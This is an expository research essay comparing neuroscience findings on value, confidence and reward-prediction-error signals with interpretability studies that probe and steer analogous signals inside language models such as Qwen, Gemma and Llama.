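Neurons might also encode which outcome is on offer, regardless of its value. If the strength of a neuron's responses to three outcomes follows an arbitrary order, there is a one in three chance that the responses will rise or fall with value, making it look like a value neuron. Rich and Wallis's decoder, which followed single decisions from moment to moment, is open to this objection because it had to distinguish four levels of reward but didn't have to put them in order.

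Suppose a researcher finds neurons whose firing perfectly matches a monkey's preferences. To show that the neurons encode value rather than preference, the researcher would need a case where the two differ. But researchers infer value from preferences, so they can't independently identify one. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no external frame of reference for calibrating value. For example, experimenters can make people prefer an item just by directing attention to it, and activity in brain areas associated with value changes too. The item's value arguably stays the same, which would suggest that the activity tracks preference, but confirming this would require a measure of value other than preference.

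Some evidence from human learning favours policies over values. Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought penalties less often. When participants later chose between options from different pairs, they tended to prefer the less punishing option to the less rewarding one, even though the less punishing option never brought a reward and the less rewarding one sometimes did. A policy learner would do this because it had learned to pick the less punishing option and avoid the less rewarding one. But a learner that stored each option's value relative to its pair's average could make the same mistake, so the experiment is stronger evidence against absolute values than against values of any kind.

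Defenders of value signals can answer several of these points with data on monkeys' choices between juices. In Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's 2008 experiment, cells that tracked the value of a juice did so in the same way whatever the alternative was. The cells do adjust to the range of values on offer, but over many trials and not for each new pair. Hayden and Niv know of this experiment but say most other studies found signals that depend on the alternatives.

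The chosen value cells are also hard to explain as identity or policy neurons. If they encoded only which juice the monkey was getting, we wouldn't expect the effects of an extra drop of each juice on their firing to match the monkey's exchange rate. The policy doesn't explain their firing either. In the session where a drop of water was worth 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid, the monkey usually took the Kool-Aid whether it was offered 6 drops or 10, so the policy could change only a little between these offers, while the chosen value rose from 6 to 10.

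The measurement problem depends on whether values only reflect preferences or generate them, a distinction Williams credits to Sripada, who defends the idea of a common currency. If value is just a summary of consistent preferences, neurons that match those preferences encode value by definition. But if value has to generate choices, experimenters can test for it without a separate measure of worth, by changing the neurons' activity and seeing whether the choices change.

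The two sides may disagree less about the juice experiments than about everyday decisions. A monkey that chooses thousands of times between amounts of two juices has good reason to weigh quantity against quality, so Hayden and Niv's claim about what brains do by default could be true even if these monkeys' brains compute values.

### Confidence in the brain's value signal

In a choice between two options, confidence grows with the gap between their values. Chosen value cells don't follow this gap. The monkey had an easier choice when the water was worth 4.1 and the Kool-Aid 1 than when the Kool-Aid was worth 3. It usually took the water in both cases, so the chosen value stayed at 4.1, and the cells' firing matched it.

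In human brain scans, value and confidence seem to be mixed. In *Automatic integration of confidence in the brain valuation signal* (2015), Lebreton, Abitbol and colleagues started from the observation that people tend to be surest of ratings near either end of a scale. They could therefore use the squared distance of a rating r from the middle of the scale m as a stand-in for confidence:

$$\text{activity} = b_V\, r + b_C\,(r-m)^2 + \text{noise}$$

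Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected confidence as well as value, even when nobody asked participants how sure they were. Suppose participants rate items from 1 to 9, and confidence is the squared distance of the rating from the midpoint, 5. If the signal is b_V times the rating plus b_C times confidence, with b_V at 1 and b_C at 0.1, it is 2.6 for an item rated 1, 5 for one rated 5, and 10.6 for one rated 9. The signal still rises with value, but more than twice as steeply in the upper half of the scale as in the lower.

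Zhang and colleagues used the same squared term to measure salience, so this regression can't distinguish salience from confidence. But Lebreton and colleagues found the pattern for ratings of age and probability as well as value, which favours confidence, because something that looks very old isn't especially rewarding or threatening.

Electrodes inside the brains of 36 people with epilepsy have since picked up both components. According to the Paris Brain Institute, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and lateral orbitofrontal cortex had a linear part that rose with how much people liked an item and a quadratic part that reflected confidence. The researchers could also partly predict a rating from activity before the item appeared. That earlier activity can't be an evaluation of the item, so it may reflect a mood or other state that biases the rating.

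In a language model, state value and confidence of success can be identical. Xu and colleagues looked for a state value defined as the probability that the model will get the answer right, so a perfectly accurate estimate of confidence in the final answer would equal the state value at every token.

### The value axis

Jiang and colleagues built their value axis from games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic, wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, the model they studied. This let the researchers decide in advance when the player would discover the criterion. They used 50 criteria, such as including a semicolon or naming a musical instrument, and checked each rewrite with either a program or a separate query to Claude.

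The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery, when the player already knows what to do. If the criterion is a dash and the player writes "The train was late – nobody minded", the researchers average Qwen's activations over the words after the dash and subtract the average over the words before it. They then average these differences over all N conversations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_c^{\,\text{after}} - \bar h_c^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

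They measure the value of any other text by averaging the cosine similarity between v and the activations at each token. Most of their results come from layer 21.

The researchers first compared the axis with Qwen's stated confidence. Qwen answered 455 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then said whether it thought each answer was correct. Readings from the axis just before Qwen gave this judgment separated the answers it usually called correct from the others with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers steered Qwen towards high value, it called partial solutions correct more often. It also said "yes" less often when asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the steering doesn't simply make it agree.

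Values on the axis were also related to backtracking. Of 4,550 solutions, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hold on". These solutions had lower values on average, and the value dropped sharply just before the model changed course. On programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter programs with fewer comments, while steering towards low value produced longer programs with rambling explanations.

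The results on damaged code are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with several damaged versions, and the correct code had a higher average value than each kind of damaged code. Shuffling the lines made the largest difference, 1.05 standard deviations. Replacing variable names with single letters came next at 0.69, ahead of logical bugs and syntax errors. A program still works when its variables are consistently renamed, so a pure estimate of success should respond more to a bug than to a change of names. The axis may therefore partly track how clear or familiar the code looks.

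#### Preferred words

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", to other words in a list. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then put each word in the list into the model's reply and measured its value. The preferred word had the highest value in 21% of trials before training, roughly chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

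The effect spread to other tasks. When asked to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the trained models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

Training therefore shifted the axis, but it shifted behaviour much more. The models chose the preferred word 88% of the time after training, up from 27%. If the axis measured how desirable each option was, it should have ranked the preferred word first far more than 36.2% of the time.

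In a second, more direct test, Jiang and colleagues steered the original model along the value axis only at the tokens that named one of the options in the user's prompt. The model chose that option most often, about 38% of the time, when there was almost no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. Raising the option's apparent value should have made the model more likely to choose it.

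The same intervention did work with another direction, the boundary axis. Jiang and colleagues built it by subtracting the paragraph in which the player discovers the criterion from the next paragraph, which follows the first positive feedback. Steering an option along this axis raised its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn approval, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in what it is doing.

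#### Later and earlier tokens

The value axis is built by subtracting earlier tokens from later ones in the same paragraph, so it could partly encode position. It separated tokens before the criterion from those after it with a score above 0.95 for 25 criteria not used to build it, but this doesn't rule out an effect of position, because the supposedly high-value tokens again came later.

Jiang and colleagues don't report a control for position, either in how they built the axis or in their supplementary steering and preference experiments. One possible control would be to take paragraphs that failed to meet the criterion, split them at similar points and subtract in the same way. The words the axis promotes most strongly include "again", "next time" and "further", which could reflect continuation as easily as success.

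Position can't explain all the results, though. When the researchers compared solutions in bands of 500 tokens, those that backtracked had lower values than the others at the same distance from the start. The value also fell just before the model changed course, whereas a position signal would have kept rising. Position probably inflates the score on the hidden-criterion games more than it affects the results on mathematics.

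### The functional welfare axis

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, used rewards instead of conversational feedback to train models to move through a maze of emoji. They chose emoji with no pleasant or unpleasant associations. A triangular ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a penalty, and a receipt marked an ordinary tile, with a small penalty for each step. At every step, the model read what lay in each direction and replied with N, E, S or W.

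The reward and penalty vectors that the researchers extracted from the trained model pointed in nearly opposite directions, partly because each vector's baseline included the other outcome. But the vectors were still nearly opposite when the researchers used only ordinary tiles as the baseline, which makes a strong shared salience signal less likely.

Williams describes what happened when the researchers steered models with these vectors on tasks unrelated to the maze:

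| Behaviour | Steering with the reward vector | Steering with the penalty vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the model's own state | More positive | More negative |
| Backtracking in reasoning | Less | More, including loops of self-doubt |
| Probability of calling its own answer correct | Higher | Lower |
| Refusing requests | Less often | More often |

The vectors from the trained model had the same effects on a copy that had never seen the maze. Vectors extracted from an untrained model's own maze paths did not align with positive and negative emotions in the same way. Han and colleagues concluded that training had connected the maze to a representation the model already had, rather than creating the axis. The effects persisted when the emoji for reward and penalty were swapped, so they don't depend on what the symbols mean. An independent extension of the work, *functional-wellbeing*,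 also found that the two vectors turned in opposite directions during training and could steer an untrained model.

The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Since that method gives the model no rewards, the axis probably reflects success at a learned goal more than reward itself. Han and colleagues interpret it as the model's estimate of whether it is achieving its goal, and make no claim about whether the model has experiences.

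The researchers measured the axis just before the model's choice produced the reward or penalty, and Williams points out that they did not look for a separate value for each available move. On mathematics problems they measured it just after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong", so the axis may partly reflect an outcome that has already happened. The effect on backtracking suggests that it could still guide a simple decision about whether to continue or try something else, but that is different from comparing the value of several options.

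### Where stated confidence comes from

Steering along either axis changes how confident a model says it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how a model produces this stated confidence. In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or work it out automatically while answering and store the result.

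The researchers steered activations at the line break right after the answer and at the colon just before the rating. Steering at the line break changed the rating, although the model had not yet reached the request for one. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Steering at the token right after the line break did not change the rating, so the earlier effect was specific to the line break.

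Next, they copied the activations at the line break from a question the model was unsure about into one it was sure about. The rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activations between two questions the model was sure about had no comparable effect, which suggests that the activations there carry confidence, not just the content of the answer. When the researchers stopped the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating hardly changed. The model therefore seems to store its confidence after answering and retrieve it later.

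Stated confidence also reflects more than how probable the model found its own words. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

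### Success, confidence or worth?

Both axes come from subtractions between successful and unsuccessful text, which could easily pick up this automatic evaluation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the confidence signals found in earlier work might be part of a more general value direction.

Both axes fit confidence of success better than the worth of options. Steering with either one changes backtracking and stated confidence, as a signal of confidence should. The value axis ranks a trained model's favourite word first in only about a third of trials and doesn't affect choices when researchers apply it to an option in the prompt. The maze experiment doesn't test for separate values for the options. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector and the boundary axis are better candidates for the worth of options.

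It is harder to say whether the axes represent anything beyond confidence in an answer. The value axis responds in the middle of a solution, before there is an answer to evaluate, so it seems broader than the stored rating that Kumaran and colleagues found. Han and colleagues' axis was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones even when confidence was similar, which also suggests that it represents more than confidence. However, answers that match on one measure of confidence may still differ on another, since word probabilities and stated confidence don't always agree.

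Varying the stakes would help separate confidence from expected reward. A question with a 90% chance of success that is worth 1 point and one with a 30% chance that is worth 3 points both have an expected reward of 0.9. If the points matter to the model, a signal of expected reward should be equal for the two questions, but a confidence signal proportional to the chance of success should be three times as high for the first. Every success in the hidden-criterion games earned the same +1, so those games can't distinguish the two.

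## How can a reward prediction error be told from a reward or a surprise?

Confidence and state value describe an agent's prospects at one moment, while a reward prediction error describes how those prospects have just changed. The best-known evidence for this signal comes from neurons that release dopamine. Xu and colleagues borrowed the name "dopamine neurons" for positions in a language model's residual stream that they think play a similar role. In both cases, a reward prediction error is hard to tell from a reward or a surprise because all three can occur together. An unexpected drop of juice, for example, is a reward, a surprise and a positive prediction error.

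### A response that moves

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with the prediction error used in reinforcement learning. When juice arrived without warning, the neurons fired a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and hardly reacted to the juice. When the cue appeared but no juice followed, the neurons fired at the cue, and then their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due.

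The prediction error follows the same pattern. If the juice counts as 1 and we ignore discounting, the error is the reward, plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one:

| Trial | Error at the cue | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without a cue | No cue | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Cue, then juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Cue, then no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

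A neuron that signalled reward would respond to the juice whether or not a cue came before it. A neuron that signalled surprise would fire more when expected juice failed to arrive. Neither would show the drop in firing that dopamine neurons show when the juice doesn't come. Not all dopamine neurons fit this description, however. Matsumoto and Hikosaka found that some also fire more at cues for an unpleasant puff of air.

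State value is harder to rule out, because dopamine activity sometimes climbs gradually as an animal approaches a reward, just as value does. *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales* (Kim et al., 2020) tested whether dopamine signals behave like value or prediction error by moving mice through a virtual corridor towards a reward and sometimes teleporting them forward. After a jump, a value signal should rise and stay high, while a prediction error should spike and fade. The dopamine signals behaved like prediction errors. Prediction errors can also climb gradually if value rises faster and faster near the reward.

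### Reward and expectation as separate terms

Brain-scan studies usually look for activity that correlates with the prediction error on each trial. *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* reports such a correlation in the nucleus accumbens, and the researchers then also checked whether the signal was a prediction error.

Such checks matter because the reward is one of the terms in the prediction error. Suppose a cue gives a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning $1, each equally often. Over many trials, the correlation between winning and the prediction error is 0.91, so a region that responded only to wins would look much like one that computed prediction errors.

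A stricter test enters the reward R and the expectation E as separate terms:

$$\text{activity} = b_R R + b_E E + \text{noise}$$

A prediction error is R − E, so b_R should be positive and b_E should be negative and equally large. For a reward signal, b_E should be zero. For a signal of unsigned surprise, |R − E|, both coefficients would be near zero in this example, because the signal is equally high for an unlikely win and an unlikely loss.

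Bayer and Glimcher (2005) applied this idea to single neurons in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*. They regressed firing on the current reward and on the rewards of earlier trials, which shape what the monkey expects. If the monkey learns with a rate of 0.5, the current reward should have a weight of 1 and the earlier ones weights of −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on, adding up to −1. The fitted weights roughly followed this pattern, with a positive weight for the current reward and negative weights that shrank for older rewards. But when outcomes were worse than expected, firing rates varied little with how much worse they were. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times per second at rest, so their firing rates have little room to fall.

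Scanners create a different problem. The cue produces an error of its own, equal to E if the person expected nothing before it, and the outcome then produces R − E. If the two events are only a few seconds apart, their slow blood responses overlap, and in the extreme case the scanner registers the sum:

$$E + (R - E) = R$$

A true prediction error can therefore look like a plain response to reward, so experimenters have to space the cue and the outcome far enough apart or vary the gap between them.

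Electrodes avoid this blurring, but their recordings have not simply confirmed the scans. In *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) studied the nucleus accumbens of people with epilepsy and found no unified error signal. Local field potentials reflect the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode, not blood flow or dopamine release, so the result doesn't refute the scans. It does mean that "the nucleus accumbens encodes prediction errors" is too broad a claim.

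### Three conditions for any prediction error

Separate regressions still depend on the researcher's numbers for reward and expectation. If the learning model is wrong, E is wrong, and b_E will be misleading. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean removed this dependence in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (2008). They asked what must be true of a signal if it is a prediction error on any scale of reward and under any rule for forming expectations. Their answer was three axioms, which in plain words are:

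1. If one outcome produces more activity than another under some expectation, it does so under every expectation.
2. If one expectation leads to more activity than another for some outcome, it does so for every outcome.
3. Outcomes that the subject fully expected all produce the same activity.

For gambles that either win or lose $5, the first axiom requires a win to produce more activity than a loss, whatever the odds. The second requires that if a win produces more activity at a 25% chance of winning than at a 75% chance, a loss does too. The third requires a certain win and a certain loss to produce equal activity, because neither is surprising. With only two possible outcomes, a signal can be written as a prediction error if and only if it meets all three axioms.

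The axioms rule out different signals. A surprise signal violates the first, because a win is more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, and less surprising when it is 75%. A pure reward signal satisfies the first axiom and never violates the second, because it doesn't depend on expectation. It violates only the third, because it responds more to a certain win than to a certain loss. An experiment therefore needs to include fully expected outcomes to rule out a pure reward signal with these axioms.

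Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher (2010) applied the axioms to human brain scans in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*. Activity in the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms, but activity in the anterior insula did not. No prediction-error model can therefore explain the insula's activity, whatever the model's learning rate or scale of reward. The researchers suggested that the insula might respond to the salience of an outcome, which fits the U-shaped responses that other studies found there.

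The third axiom requires the signal to be the same for a certain win and a certain loss, so a brain region may pass only because noisy measurements hid a real difference. The evidence that the insula fails is therefore stronger than the evidence that the striatum passes. Passing also doesn't show what the brain does with the signal.

### Does dopamine signal causes instead?

*Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) proposes instead that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In this model, an animal that receives a reward looks back and learns what tends to come before it. Roughly, if a light precedes 90% of rewards but only 20% of randomly chosen moments, the difference of 70 percentage points suggests that the light is related to the reward. The dopamine signal often resembles a prediction error because unexplained rewards are the ones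 whose causes an animal should look for.

The two accounts differ when rewards arrive at random. As mice learn that sugar water sometimes arrives in a place, each drop should become slightly less surprising, so the prediction error should shrink or stay about the same. Jeong and colleagues found instead that the dopamine response to random drops grew with experience, as their model predicted.

Other evidence also supported the prediction-error account. Earlier in 2022, Amo and colleagues had reported in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error in machine learning* that the dopamine response moved gradually from the reward back towards the cue as mice learned. Simple versions of the theory predict this gradual shift, but many earlier recordings had not shown it.

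Qian and colleagues (2025) later tested the causal model in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then added extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the odour fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue announced them. The causal model failed to predict this difference. A prediction-error model can explain it by giving the waiting period between trials its own value. Unannounced rewards raise that value, so the odour improves the animal's prospects by less.

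Another result counts against the standard prediction-error models. In *Few-shot learning* (2023), Burke, Jeong and colleagues gave one group of mice a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward over the same total time. Each pairing produced about ten times as much learning, in both behaviour and dopamine. A model that updates its estimate by a fixed fraction on every trial can't explain this. So neither the original causal model nor a simple trial-by-trial learner accounts for all the results, although both can be amended. The "dopamine neurons" in a language model are named after a signal whose meaning neuroscientists still dispute.

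### Prediction errors in Llama

In 2024, Demircan and colleagues published the first detailed search for such errors in a large language model, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement-learning tasks as text. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the choices and rewards in its prompt. They then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. Some features closely matched temporal-difference errors, another name for the error δ that compares successive value estimates. Interfering with these features disrupted the model's later temporal-difference errors and action values.

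Llama was trained only to predict the next token, so nobody had built this signal into it. As with brain scans, a feature that matches the computed errors could be tracking either the error or the reward it contains. The interventions are better evidence that the features are part of a learning process, because a feature that only recorded rewards would also affect learning, but less specifically.

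### "Value neurons" and the length of the question

Xu and colleagues looked for prediction errors in a model that solves a problem and gets no reward until the end. They used temporal-difference training to teach a small probe to estimate state value, and their value neurons are the few positions that matter most to that probe. Suppose the probe estimates a 40% chance of success at one step and 70% at the next, with no reward in between. The gap of 0.3 counts as the probe's error, so training moves the earlier estimate towards the later one. At the last step, the probe learns from the actual reward of 1 or 0.

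Xu and colleagues tested how well the value neurons predict success before the model has written anything. The scores below are averages over four small models, and 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | MATH500 (mathematics) | ARC (science questions) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all positions | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
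| Model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Question length, which can be measured without looking inside the network, comes second. Its advantage over chance is about 70% as large as the value neurons'. For Qwen3.5-0.8B it beats them on both tests (0.77 to 0.71 and 0.65 to 0.63). The value neurons may contain information that length doesn't, but the averages can't establish that. A regression with both predictors would show whether they do.

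The comparison may also slightly overstate how well the value neurons perform, because Xu and colleagues report their score at whichever pruning level worked best. Unless they chose that level using separate data, picking the best of several results raises the score. On GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems, a probe trained on MATH500 scored 0.69, compared with 0.66 for question length.

Before the model starts to answer, its activations depend only on the prompt, so every attempt at a question begins with the same estimate. At that point, state value is the same thing as how difficult the question is for this model. The scores rise above 0.8 at the last token of a finished answer, but the only reward left to predict by then is the grade for text already written. Testing whether the neurons track changes in expected reward therefore requires readings from the middle of a solution.

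The neurons don't come from training with rewards. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. If value neurons are defined as the top 1% of positions in each model, about 36 per layer, the two models have roughly 16 per layer in common, compared with less than one expected by chance.

### What zeroing the neurons shows

The most dramatic result comes from zeroing value neurons in a single layer. An earlier version of the paper includes a second probe, trained only on whether the final answer was right. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 after zeroing 1% of positions. Accuracy without zeroing was 75.2%.

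| Layer | Neurons from the temporal-difference probe | Neurons from the final-reward probe | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 74.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the temporal-difference probe finds neurons more critical to reasoning. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the neurons are critical because they represent value. An agent that lost only its estimate of success should become worse at judging when to change course. It's not obvious why it would also lose nearly all its ability to solve problems, as the model did when the researchers zeroed neurons in layer 5.

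A more mundane explanation is that some of these positions usually hold large numbers. Later layers depend on the overall scale of the residual stream, so replacing a large number with zero can disrupt them all. The revised version, from November 2026, names large activations as a possible confound. It leaves that issue to future work, along with whether the probe would pick the same neurons from a new set of solutions. It also credits an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving the researchers' understanding of the results.

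The revision adds some controls. In layer 2, zeroing massive activations, a known kind of extremely large activation, changed accuracy by less than one point. Zeroing rogue dimensions, positions that dominate measures of similarity between activations, lowered it by 9.4 points, while zeroing value neurons lowered it by 38.2. These results make the simplest version of the objection less likely. But massive activations typically occupy only a handful of positions, so a fairer comparison would zero as many positions as there are value neurons, chosen at random from those with equally large activations. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average instead of zero would also help.

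### How the "dopamine neurons" changed between versions

The earlier version identified dopamine neurons individually. Xu and colleagues took problems where the model succeeded after a low initial estimate and problems where it failed after a high one. They standardised each neuron's activity within a response, smoothed it, and recorded the highest peak in each unexpected success and the lowest trough in each unexpected failure. A neuron's "dopamine score" was its typical peak minus its typical trough, and the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer were classed as dopamine neurons.

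This score can be high for a neuron unrelated to success, because any activity that varies around its own average has a peak above zero and a trough below it. An unrelated neuron that rose and fell in a regular wave every 200 tokens would score about 2.7. One that jumped at random from token to token would score around 1 or less, because smoothing flattens it. The score therefore tends to be higher for slowly drifting activity, which also produced false action-value neurons in the striatum. A simple control would be to swap the two groups, measuring peaks in the failures and troughs in the successes. Only a neuron whose activity depended on the outcome would score lower after the swap.

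The individual examples are more persuasive than the score. In one, a layer 5 neuron spikes around the 200th token, where the model derives a key result in a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, the same neuron dips between the 300th and 400th tokens, where the model makes a mistake. But the researchers chose this neuron and these solutions because they fit the pattern.

The revised version keeps the examples but relies mainly on a second probe. It divides each solution into paragraphs, averages the activations within each one, and trains the probe to predict the step's temporal-difference error. Since no reward arrives before the end and discounting is negligible, this is just the change in the estimated chance of success:

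$$\delta_t \approx V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The revision changed the claims less than the method. Both versions present the two kinds of neuron as parts of a reward subsystem. The revision makes explicit that the biological names are analogies for what the neurons compute, and that the neurons are positions selected by a trained probe, not established cell types. It also makes a stronger claim about confidence. In the earlier version, the value neurons predicted the model's accuracy over 32 attempts about as well as a probe on all positions did, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.46. The revision reports that they predict clearly better than that probe, though it uses a different set of models and a different measure, and adds question length as another predictor for comparison.

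### Applying the axioms

For a step in the middle of a solution, the new chance of success serves as the outcome and the previous chance as the expectation. A prediction error signal should then be higher when the new chance is higher, lower when the previous chance was higher, and the same whenever the two are equal. A step that keeps the chance at 10% should produce the same reading as one that keeps it at 90%.

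Xu and colleagues can't test the last condition, because they keep only steps where the estimated chance of success changed by more than 0.3. This filter removes the steps where nothing surprising happens, and those steps would distinguish a prediction error from an estimate of how well things are going. They don't discuss this consequence; it is an inference from their filter. There is a good reason to filter out small changes, since many would be noise. If a researcher estimates each chance from 16 completions, the difference between two chances near 50% has a standard error of about 0.18.

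The filter also makes the two harder to distinguish among the remaining steps, because a large rise has to end high and a large fall has to end low. If the old and new chances were independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a neuron that followed only the new chance would correlate with the change at 0.71 across all steps and at 0.89 across the steps that pass the filter.

Even with the filter, the match is modest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the errors averaged 0.28 across layers. With a threshold of 0.1 it was 0.15, with 0.2 it was 0.27, and with 0.4 it was 0.19.

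The dopamine neurons have a practical use. Xu and colleagues had a model write four candidates for each next paragraph and continue with the one that the probe scored highest. Accuracy on part of MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 77.8%, compared with 75.0% for an alternative method of scoring steps. On GSM8K it rose from 90.7% to 94.4%. These gains can't show that the probe detects prediction errors. All four candidates start from the same point, so V(s_t) is the same for each. Ranking them by the change in value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the new value, and a good value probe would make the same choices.

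A direct test needs four kinds of steps, in which the chance of success rises from low to high, falls from high to low, stays low or stays high. Researchers could create them by inserting a correct key step, a mistake or a harmless restatement into a half-finished solution, much as Kim and colleagues teleported their mice. To overcome the noise, they could run many more completions for the steps where the chance stays the same. An even simpler test could use the hidden-criterion games of Jiang and colleagues. The first +1 after a player finds the criterion is more surprising than the fifth, so a prediction error should shrink over the game while a reward signal stays constant.

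### An outcome that the model already knew about

The closest existing experiment, in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), placed language models in a text maze where a wind was certain to carry the player to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message announced the destination three steps ahead. After the wind, the model read the same statement of its gain or loss whether or not the destination had been announced. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated good outcomes from bad ones, and measured it at the model's first decision after the wind.

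If this direction carried a prediction error, it should have separated good from bad outcomes when they came as a surprise, but not when the message had announced them. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted and tested on announced outcomes separated good from bad with a score of 0.83, while one fitted and tested on unannounced outcomes scored 0.67. Three of the other four models also scored higher on announced outcomes. The exception, GPT-oss-20B, scored 0.89 on announced outcomes and 0.94 on unannounced ones. In every model, fully expected gains and losses produced clearly different readings, which violates the third axiom.

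The timing doesn't fit a prediction error either. An error should appear at the announcement and then vanish. In Qwen3-4B, the readings for good and bad futures separated as soon as the message arrived and stayed separate until the wind came. The gap between the average readings grew slightly during that time, as it should for a value signal when an outcome is approaching. It also grew in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, but shrank in Gemma-3-4B.

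To find out where the reading after the wind came from, Li and colleagues edited transcripts. Swapping the good announcement alone for the bad one reversed the average difference in the reading between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the report of where the player had landed removed only 18% of that difference. The direction therefore seems to retain information from the announcement. It isn't a good measure of state value in the original model, since it added only about 3% to the explained variation in the rewards still to come. After reinforcement learning in the maze, that figure rose to between 30% and 38%, but the reading still depended heavily on the announcement.

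These results don't exclude prediction errors elsewhere in the same networks. Li and colleagues looked for a direction that separates good from bad outcomes, and a brief prediction error could have appeared and faded while the model was reading about the wind, before its next decision. To test the signal Xu and colleagues describe against the third axiom, one could train a probe on the unannounced landings at that earlier moment, then check whether its response disappears when the message has already revealed the outcome.

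## Can value be stored as a distribution instead of one number?

The tests for a prediction error compare each outcome with a single expectation, the average reward. But cues that predict different rewards can have the same average. One cue might always bring 5 drops of juice, and another either 1 drop or 9 with equal chance. Both average 5, but an animal that needs at least 6 drops should choose the second. In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns how likely each amount of future reward is, not only the average. AI researchers developed the method to train game-playing programs, and neuroscientists have since looked for something like it in the brain.

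### Optimistic and pessimistic units

A standard learner moves its prediction by the same fraction of every error, so the prediction settles at the average. A distributional learner has many units. Each has its own prediction V_i and two learning rates, one for outcomes better than it predicted and one for outcomes that were worse:

$$\delta_i = r - V_i, \qquad V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases}\alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0\\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i \le 0\end{cases}$$

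A unit with learning rates of 0.09 for positive errors and 0.01 for negative ones might start by predicting 5 for the cue that brings a reward of 1 or 9. A reward of 9 raises its prediction by 0.36, while a reward of 1 lowers it by only 0.04, so the prediction tends to climb. As it climbs, the positive errors shrink and the negative ones grow. At 8.2, a reward of 9 raises the prediction by 0.072 and a reward of 1 lowers it by the same amount, so on average it stays there.

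What matters is the share of learning that comes from positive errors, t = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). The prediction settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

$$t\,(9 - V) = (1 - t)\,(V - 1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = 1 + 8t$$

| Unit | Prediction for 1 or 9 | Prediction for a sure 5 | Error if the first cue unexpectedly brings 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, t = 0.1 | 1.8 | 5 | +3.2 |
| Neutral, t = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
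| Optimistic, t = 0.9 | 8.2 | 5 | −3.2 |
| Average of the three | 5 | 5 | 0 |

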